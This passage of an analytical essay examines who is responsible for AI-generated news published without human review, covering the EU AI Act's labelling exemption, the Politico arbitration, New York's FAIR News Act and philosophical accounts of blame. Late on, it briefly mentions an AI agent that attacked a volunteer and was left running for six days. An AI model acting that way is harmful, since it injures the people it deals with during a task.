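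Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot easily control how much people submit. The operator of a pipeline is in a better position because they decide how much it produces. Suppose that checking an item properly takes six minutes and that the reader in the example has five hours a day, enough for 50 items. If the pipeline publishes 100 items, 0.4 errors remain in the half the reader checks and one in the half they don't, for a total of 1.4. If the operator limits the pipeline to 50 items, 0.4 errors are published, compared with one if nobody reviewed them.

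This cap is a form of input control, and it makes review feasible. Journal Métro already works this way, publishing only what its single editor can verify. Readers lose 50 stories a day, about 49 of which would have been correct. For lists of sports results, that loss may outweigh the benefit of review, and an operator could reasonably publish them unreviewed and keep the reviewer's time for council votes.

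### Readers and the people in the story

Readers catch some of the errors that get through, and the people a story is about often have the best chance of noticing them. Several cases on Tobitt's list show who checked the text and who noticed the problem.

| Case | Check before publication | Who noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET's 77 financial explainers (2023) | Editors expanded and edited the AI drafts | Critics found errors in one article, and staff then audited all 77 | Corrections to 41 |
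| A list of the best Dutch books in Harper's Bazaar (2025) | Unclear | The author of a book on the list | A corrected version; the publisher later admitted using AI |
| A New York Times book review (2026) | The reviewer missed passages that his AI tool had taken from The Guardian | A reader | An editor's note, and no more work for the reviewer |
| A Canadian politician's words in The New York Times (2026) | The reporter did not check a quotation that AI had made from a summary | Unclear | A correction more than two weeks later |
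| The blog of Peter Vandermeersch, a former media executive (2026) | He trusted AI summaries | A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC | The journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts |

The people who noticed the errors usually knew something that ordinary readers did not. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and the Dutch novelist knew the plot of his own book. A false summary of a drainage contract may have no reader who knows the contract, or the contractor may see the mistake and not want to correct it because it favours the company.

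The CNET case is the most informative because, after complaints about one story, staff checked all 77 articles. They corrected more than half. Most corrections seem to have been small, such as fixing an incomplete company name, and the editor-in-chief said only a few articles needed substantial changes. Editors had already worked on all these drafts, so the case is further evidence that ordinary editing misses a lot. But people at the same organisation found the errors once they looked for them, which suggests that the first round failed because of how the editors checked.

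It also shows how little we can learn from a count of corrections. An outlet publishes a correction only if someone notices the error and reports it, and the outlet agrees to act. Vandermeersch had noticed invented quotations in two of his articles months before NRC's investigation and left them uncorrected. Suppose an outlet publishes 0.8 errors a day, or 292 a year. If readers notice a fifth of them and report half of those, and the outlet accepts 80 per cent of the reports, it will publish 23 corrections and leave 269 errors uncorrected. To find out what Redazione Zero's four corrections mean, someone would have to check a random sample of its articles.

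Even a quick correction may come too late. What's New in Publishing describes an AI-assisted story in The Economic Times that included an invented quotation from the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. Other sites copied the article, search engines indexed it, and versions of the quotation later appeared in language models' answers. Correcting the original page does not correct those copies. If another pipeline uses one of them as a source, an automated checker comparing the new article with that source will find that the quotation matches.

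## What rules accept as human control, and who answers for unread text

A false quotation can pass every automated check in a pipeline without anyone comparing it with what the speaker said. In the European Union, a lack of human review can now mean that a publisher must disclose its use of AI. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter such text must tell readers so. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Regulators therefore have to decide which kinds of human involvement are enough, and their answer is the most direct official ruling so far on whether choosing the inputs counts.

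### What the AI Act's exemption requires

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

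An AI-written council summary clearly falls under the rule. The Commission counts politics and public administration as matters of public interest even at local level, and one of its examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, published on a newspaper's website. The operator of the council service is a "deployer" under the Act, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. According to the Commission, having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. It does not require technical control, so the operator has the duty even though the supplier built the model.

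Paragraph 133 of the guidelines requires a publisher to meet both conditions of the exemption, and paragraph 134 defines the first. Human review is a deliberate examination of the substance of the text by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, who has to at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body controls the content "in practice", with authority to approve, alter or reject its substance. The editor's reasons can include whether the information is accurate and whether the sources are trustworthy.

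Paragraph 135 lists what is not enough to count as human control, including much of what operators call input control. Having an editorial policy is not enough, so an operator cannot rely on standing instructions. Automated review is also insufficient, which rules out relying on a checker and a publishing threshold. Spell-checking and quick approval without real engagement fail too. The guidelines do not address the choice of topic, but one of their examples of a failure is a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate review or editorial control. Somebody presumably chose that topic, and the website still fails.

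An operator who sets the rules and could withdraw any summary might still try to qualify through the word "or" by claiming editorial control, but if nobody uses that authority on the text, it is hard to describe it as control exercised in practice. The operator could point out that the editor-in-chief of a large newspaper has editorial control without reading every article. The best answer is that the editor-in-chief delegates to section editors who do read the articles, whereas the operator delegates to software.

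Sampling is less certain. If the operator checks ten of the week's 60 summaries before release, those ten should qualify for the exemption. The other 50 probably don't, because the exemption depends on how each text was handled, and the Commission hasn't indicated that checking some texts can exempt the rest.

Under paragraph 136, the exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, and the publisher must then treat the result as AI text. Even if McClatchy's reporter reviewed every sentence of her article, a version that the company's software writes from it needs its own review or a label. The Commission treats translation the same way, so a person has to review the translated text even if a person wrote the original.

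Choosing the inputs does not by itself count as human control, because a person has to examine the text after the machine's last substantive contribution. Someone who only chooses the inputs finishes before the machine has contributed anything.

Under paragraph 137, publishers can use an approved code of practice to show that they review their text. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that publishers are expected under the code to document their workflows, not merely assert that a review took place. Paragraph 138 defines editorial responsibility as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds it to be easy to find. Under the law enforcement exception in paragraph 139, the police may publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without a review or a label if the law authorises it. Dropping both safeguards here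 is surprising, since a false warning could do far more harm than a false report about a library.

An outlet such as Redazione Zero can publish unread text and still comply with the rule by labelling its articles. A publisher who neither reads nor labels the text risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Most template systems probably fall outside the rule, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

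### Selection in European media law

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law of 2024, seems at first to support the opposite answer. Paragraph 140 of the guidelines quotes the Act's definition of editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection of programmes or press publications and over their organisation. The definition applies whether or not national law makes anyone liable for the content, and it does not mention reading or checking. An operator who has the site cover every full council meeting and sorts the summaries by town and date could claim to fit the definition closely.

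A court could reasonably accept choosing the meetings as selection, because the council service publishes nearly everything it writes and the choice of meetings therefore largely determines which summaries appear. The opposing argument is that "selection" here means choosing among finished works. A broadcaster can watch a drama series before buying it, whereas the operator chooses a meeting before it has taken place.

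Winning this argument would give the operator editorial responsibility, but they would still have to label the summaries, because the AI Act's exemption also requires review or editorial control. Listing the two conditions separately would be redundant if responsibility implied review. The Commission wants regulators to interpret editorial responsibility in line with media law, but treats it as a distinct concept that can also apply to publishers outside the media.

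There are good reasons to hold the person who chooses the inputs responsible for the result, even if choosing tells them nothing about it. That person decides that the publication will exist, usually benefits from it and can end it. Similarly, a restaurant owner who picks the menu, the suppliers and the cook has to answer for a case of food poisoning even without having seen the dish, but picking them doesn't count as inspecting the food. Media law needs to identify the responsible person so that readers and regulators know whom to approach, while the AI Act's exemption also depends on whether anyone reviewed the text.

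### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, won a stronger rule than a label through their union, the PEN Guild. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect jobs. Another clause requires any use of AI to help with newsgathering, including collecting and organising information, to comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics "and involve human oversight", but it does not define oversight. MediaPost's *AI Fail* prints the clause at length but calls it the company's AI policy, while Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, quotes the same words as contract language.

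The dispute concerned two tools. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and vice-presidential debate, and this coverage appeared prominently on Politico's homepage. Report-Builder, developed with Capitol AI, launched in March 2025. It let paying subscribers request policy reports, which the software wrote from Politico's archive with citations to its journalists' work.

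Report-Builder is a useful test of input control because Politico had chosen its sources well. The software drew on professional reporting that editors had already checked. But subscribers chose the topics, and a topic can contain a mistake. A member of staff asked what two organisations that do not exist, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying for. The tool described the weavers' campaign on data privacy and the plumbers' interest in a bill on taxing tips. Tani also reports that the tool wrote of a "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the American abortion ruling, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and Politico had broken the news in advance.

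The live coverage had similar problems. Roush (2025), in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*, describes the union's complaint that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union alleged that the company removed these errors without publishing corrections. According to MediaPost, a summary tool called LETO, apparently the same system, was subject to editorial control but worked so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, the editors had little chance to use their authority over the text.

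Management argued that newsroom standards did not apply to Report-Builder. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, quotes Nieman Lab's account of the hearing. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that he would not publish some of the tool's reports as articles because they did not reflect reality. But he said the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output.

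That argument is circular because it treats the absence of review as the reason the tool needed none. Management argued more convincingly that Report-Builder was like a search engine, since nobody expects an editor to read search results before a subscriber sees them. The comparison fails because Report-Builder composed new sentences and presented them as a Politico product, whereas a search engine returns what journalists wrote.

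The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had introduced both tools without the notice, bargaining or human oversight that the contract required. Live Summaries appeared without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. Report-Builder produced reports of about 500 words that contained "glaring errors" and received no editorial review.

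The parent union published this account, so it emphasizes the findings that helped its members. The ruling also interprets one contract and does not bind other companies. Management does not seem to have argued that choosing the archive and building the tool were themselves a form of oversight, so the arbitrator may never have considered that exact claim. Still, he found that Politico had not provided the human oversight it had promised, even though people there had chosen the sources, configured the system and decided to release it.

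The two sides then negotiated a remedy for several months. In May 2026 the union announced, in the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries. The ruling had not banned such tools, and the company could presumably have offered to have editors review the reports, but that would have removed most of the appeal of a product that answers each subscriber's question on demand.

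### New York's bill and the question of authorship

New York came close to legally requiring human review for all news media. The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required a human worker to review AI-generated news before publication, with authority to approve, reject or change it. Choosing topics would not have met that requirement. But the bill did not define review, so an outlet might have complied by giving a worker 44 seconds to check each article.

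Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill in June 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires only a conspicuous label on news that generative AI substantially created. A court could order a publisher to comply and impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly passed it 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

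The bill is not yet law. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, and no decision had been publicly reported by 5 December. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users about possible inaccuracies. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought it was too broad and might violate free-speech protections. Opponents of the FAIR News Act also object on free-speech grounds, so the veto may indicate what she will do, although the vetoed bill covered all generative AI systems and the FAIR News Act covers only news.

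The bill has an unusual exemption for content that is eligible for copyright registration, which needs no label. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* concludes that the law may have little practical effect, because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible. Pipelines that publish unread text can't rely on the exemption in the same way, because of how the US Copyright Office treats prompts.

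In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). A person can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not merely by supplying prompts. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, a picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, and the picture also included a human hand that did not belong there. The Office did not accept that revising a prompt many times would change its conclusion. A passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) shows that the Office limited its conclusion to the technology then generally available.

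This reasoning resembles the case against input control, since an instruction to summarise Tuesday's meeting also leaves most of the wording undecided. But the Office was deciding who counts as an author, not who oversees a system or is responsible for what it publishes. A newspaper is responsible for the readers' letters it prints even though it isn't their author, and an author can own an article without having checked any of its facts.

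New York's exemption would make that difference matter in practice. Suppose Hochul signs the bill and both it and the AI Act apply to the council service, whose operator has publicly accepted editorial responsibility.

| What the operator did | Label under the AI Act | Label under the New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the meeting and published the summary unread | Required | Probably required |
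| Compared the draft with the transcript and changed nothing | Not required | Probably required |
| Rewrote the draft in livelier prose without checking the facts | Probably required | Probably not required |

Choosing the meeting is not enough under either law, but the two laws treat an operator who reads the draft differently. Spending 20 minutes on a careful comparison adds no expression to the text, so it probably wouldn't qualify for copyright or for New York's exemption. A stylish rewrite that keeps the false report about the library would probably qualify for both. The European label would therefore be a much more useful guide to whether anyone checked the news.

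### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

None of these rules settles who deserves blame when unread text does harm. A person answers for a publication if others can demand an explanation, a correction or compensation from them. They deserve blame only if they did something wrong. Often the person who answers for a mistake is also to blame for it, but an operator can owe residents a correction for a mistake that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

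Philosophers often explain why a person deserves blame for harm they could not prevent at the time by tracing it to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake when a child steps into the road, but still deserves blame for the injury because they could have decided to take a taxi a few hours earlier. This kind of tracing starts from a harm and works backward, whereas the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires that someone understand the system and their own accountability for it.

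At the earlier moment, the person must have been able to choose differently and to foresee the kind of harm that followed. They need not have foreseen the details. The driver, for example, did not know which child would be in the road. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas questioned how often people meet the foresight requirement. One of his examples is a man who lays off his staff with great insensitivity. The man deliberately became callous as a teenager to be popular, and could not have known then that he would one day be dismissing employees. Most people still blame him, but it is hard to find an earlier choice at which he could have foreseen the harm.

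This account makes the choice of inputs to a content pipeline very important. On the night of the council meeting, the operator was asleep and could not have stopped the summary. Months before, they had decided which model to use, whether to test it on postponed votes and whether to publish without reading. If they knew or should have known that such software misreports votes, blame for the library report can be traced to those decisions. How much the operator decides in advance is therefore a good reason to hold them responsible, but it doesn't show that they oversaw the output, just as a drunk driver's decision to drive doesn't help them see the road.

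### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Machines that learn may weaken this link to an earlier choice. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that they create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither may be able to predict it, even with reasonable care. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control, and concluded that nobody would be to blame for some harms.

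The argument fits generative systems fairly well. Neither the operator of the council service nor anyone at the supplier chose the word "close". The operator could not predict that particular sentence, but knows that language models sometimes make false statements and can decide whether to publish their output unread. A person who releases a bull into a village street cannot predict whom it will injure, and that uncertainty makes the decision worse. The gap is therefore narrower than it seems. It remains where a system does something its operator had no reason to expect even as a possibility, and such cases should become rarer as people learn how these systems fail.

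Legislators can also assign responsibility directly. The AI Act does this for labelling by holding the deployer responsible without requiring technical control. Such a rule ensures that someone is answerable, but it can't make that person blameworthy, which was Matthias's concern.

The opposite danger is holding the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at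 that altitude, lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

Reviewers in a content pipeline can easily end up in this role. If a company gives an editor 300 drafts a day to approve, the editor will miss errors, and the company can then say that a person approved each one. Requiring human review and nothing more can make this worse, because it gives the company someone to blame. The Commission's insistence on relevant knowledge and substantive engagement helps, because a company that allows a minute per draft would struggle to show either.

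People who choose inputs can also become crumple zones, depending on who they work for. A junior employee who picks meetings from a calendar, and whose name appears at the foot of each summary, may have no say over the model, the threshold or the decision to publish unread text. If the company blames that employee for the library report, it treats the most visible choice as though it were the most important. The owner of the council service is not a crumple zone, because they set up the arrangement and can change it.

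### Sweden's responsible editor

Sweden has long required the owner of a periodical to appoint a responsible editor and notify the authorities, so it is clear who answers for the content before anything goes wrong. PRV, the Swedish agency that keeps the register, lists the requirements on its page *Responsible editor*. The editor must be a natural person, so neither a company nor a piece of software can take the role, and must be at least 18 years old, resident in Sweden and not bankrupt.

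Normally only this editor is liable for offences committed through the publication. *Publications based on crimes*, a paper from Lund University, calls this the principle of sole responsibility and explains that journalists, sources and technical staff are immune under it, apart from exceptions such as espionage and treason. *The Freedom of the Press Act* also bars anyone from prosecuting or suing over an abuse of press freedom except under the Act itself. According to Euromedia Research Group's *Sweden*, the editor-in-chief always pays the fine or goes to jail, which is thought to make it harder for outsiders to intimidate reporters.

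Under Swedish law, an editor cannot avoid liability by showing that they never read the item. The law treats the contents, for the purpose of liability, as though they had appeared with the editor's knowledge and consent. This is a legal fiction, since the editor of a daily newspaper cannot read every line, but it gives the editor a strong reason to organise the newsroom so that somebody competent does.

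The law punishes the responsible editor for other people's mistakes, which resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. But the editor also has power over the publication, whereas Elish's operators had to answer for systems they could not change. The editor may supervise the publication and decide its contents, nothing may appear against the editor's will, and any agreement that restricts this power is void.

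The rule covers only 18 specific offences, such as defamation, and most mistakes are not offences. A Swedish editor would probably face no penalty for the false report that the council voted to close the library, because it defames nobody, but could face one for a false report that the librarian had stolen from the till. Sole responsibility therefore gives an operator good reason to exclude crime and disciplinary hearings, as Redazione Zero's charter does for crime and court reporting, but little reason to check the vote on a drainage contract.

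### A careful operator and a negligent one

Suppose two people run identical services that report on council meetings in neighbouring towns, and both publish a false report that the council voted to close the library. Neither read the report first. Before launch, the first operator tested the service on 200 old meetings, including some with postponed votes, all of which it reported correctly. This operator reads complaints every Friday, and this error is the first of its kind. The second operator has received three complaints since the spring about postponements reported as decisions, and each time corrected the page but left the instructions unchanged.

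Residents of both towns have the same claim to a correction, and the AI Act requires both operators to label the text for their readers. Under Swedish law, both operators would also be liable if the summary had defamed someone, and the Friday review would at most affect the penalty.

Tracing gives very different results for them. The first operator chose a harmless task and took sensible precautions, so it is hard to find an earlier decision that deserves much blame. They did choose to publish the text unread, and someone who thinks this is always reckless with news about public decisions will blame them for it. Pointing out that the task was harmless does not rebut that criticism, because the risk came from how the service published and not from the subject. But if a test on 200 meetings revealed no problem, the decision was at least defensible.

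The second operator could foresee almost exactly what happened. Each complaint gave them a new chance to act, so we don't need to trace the blame back to a choice made at launch. They are to blame for doing nothing more after they fixed the third page on Friday afternoon. There is no responsibility gap here, since the operator knew how the system failed and had a simple way to reduce the risk.

An operator can also move from the first position to the second without choosing new inputs, because each error they learn of makes the next one more foreseeable. The person behind MJ Rathbun set the agent a harmless task but left it running for six days after it attacked a volunteer, so the case for blaming them is much stronger for those six days than for the original task.

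If blame depends on what an operator knew, operators have an incentive not to read complaints, because someone who never looks at them can plead ignorance more easily than someone who reads them all. The usual remedy is to blame people for what they should have known. A person who publishes 60 summaries a week about public decisions should know roughly how often the summaries are wrong, and can be blamed for choosing not to find out.

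### What accepting responsibility achieves

Operators of pipelines that publish unread text often offer to take responsibility for it. RuntimeWire's founder considers himself responsible for fixing every error, and the publisher of Redazione Zero personally decides on corrections. Such a commitment does not keep false sentences out of the next morning's edition, so a sceptic could dismiss it as an easy way to sound careful.

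Having a named owner does help after publication. A resident who finds the library open, contrary to what the page said, can write to that person, who can correct the page and compensate anyone who has lost money or reputation. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, so Scott Shambaugh had nobody to ask for either. An owner who publicly accepts responsibility also makes it harder to blame the junior employee who picked the meeting. People who have been wronged usually want someone to acknowledge it, and software cannot do that on an operator's behalf.

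Responsibility can also prevent errors indirectly, if it costs the operator enough to change what they do. Suppose checking a summary against its transcript takes 20 minutes and costs €10 in wages. If 2 per cent of summaries are wrong and the checker catches 60 per cent of those, each check prevents 0.012 errors on average. The operator spends about €833 for every error prevented (10 / 0.012). An operator who considers only their own money won't pay for checking unless a missed error costs them more than that.

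Most published errors cost the operator nothing, because nobody complains. If one in 20 leads to a complaint with consequences, those complaints would have to cost about €16,700 each on average for checking to pay for itself. A correction notice and an apology cost far less than that, but a defamation claim could easily cost that much. On these invented figures, a profit-minded operator would check stories that accuse named people and publish stories about council votes unread.

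The penalties in the AI Act and the New York bill hardly change this calculation, because they apply to missing labels, not to false statements. Since a label costs almost nothing to add, most operators will label 60 summaries a week rather than check them, unless readers avoid labelled news so strongly that the exemption is worth a checker's wages.

An operator's announcement that they take full responsibility changes the calculation only if it makes complaints more frequent or more expensive. The contact details that the Commission wants publishers to display should make them more frequent. If one published error in five led to a complaint with consequences, instead of one in 20, checking would pay for itself when those complaints cost an average of about €4,200 each, down from about €16,700.
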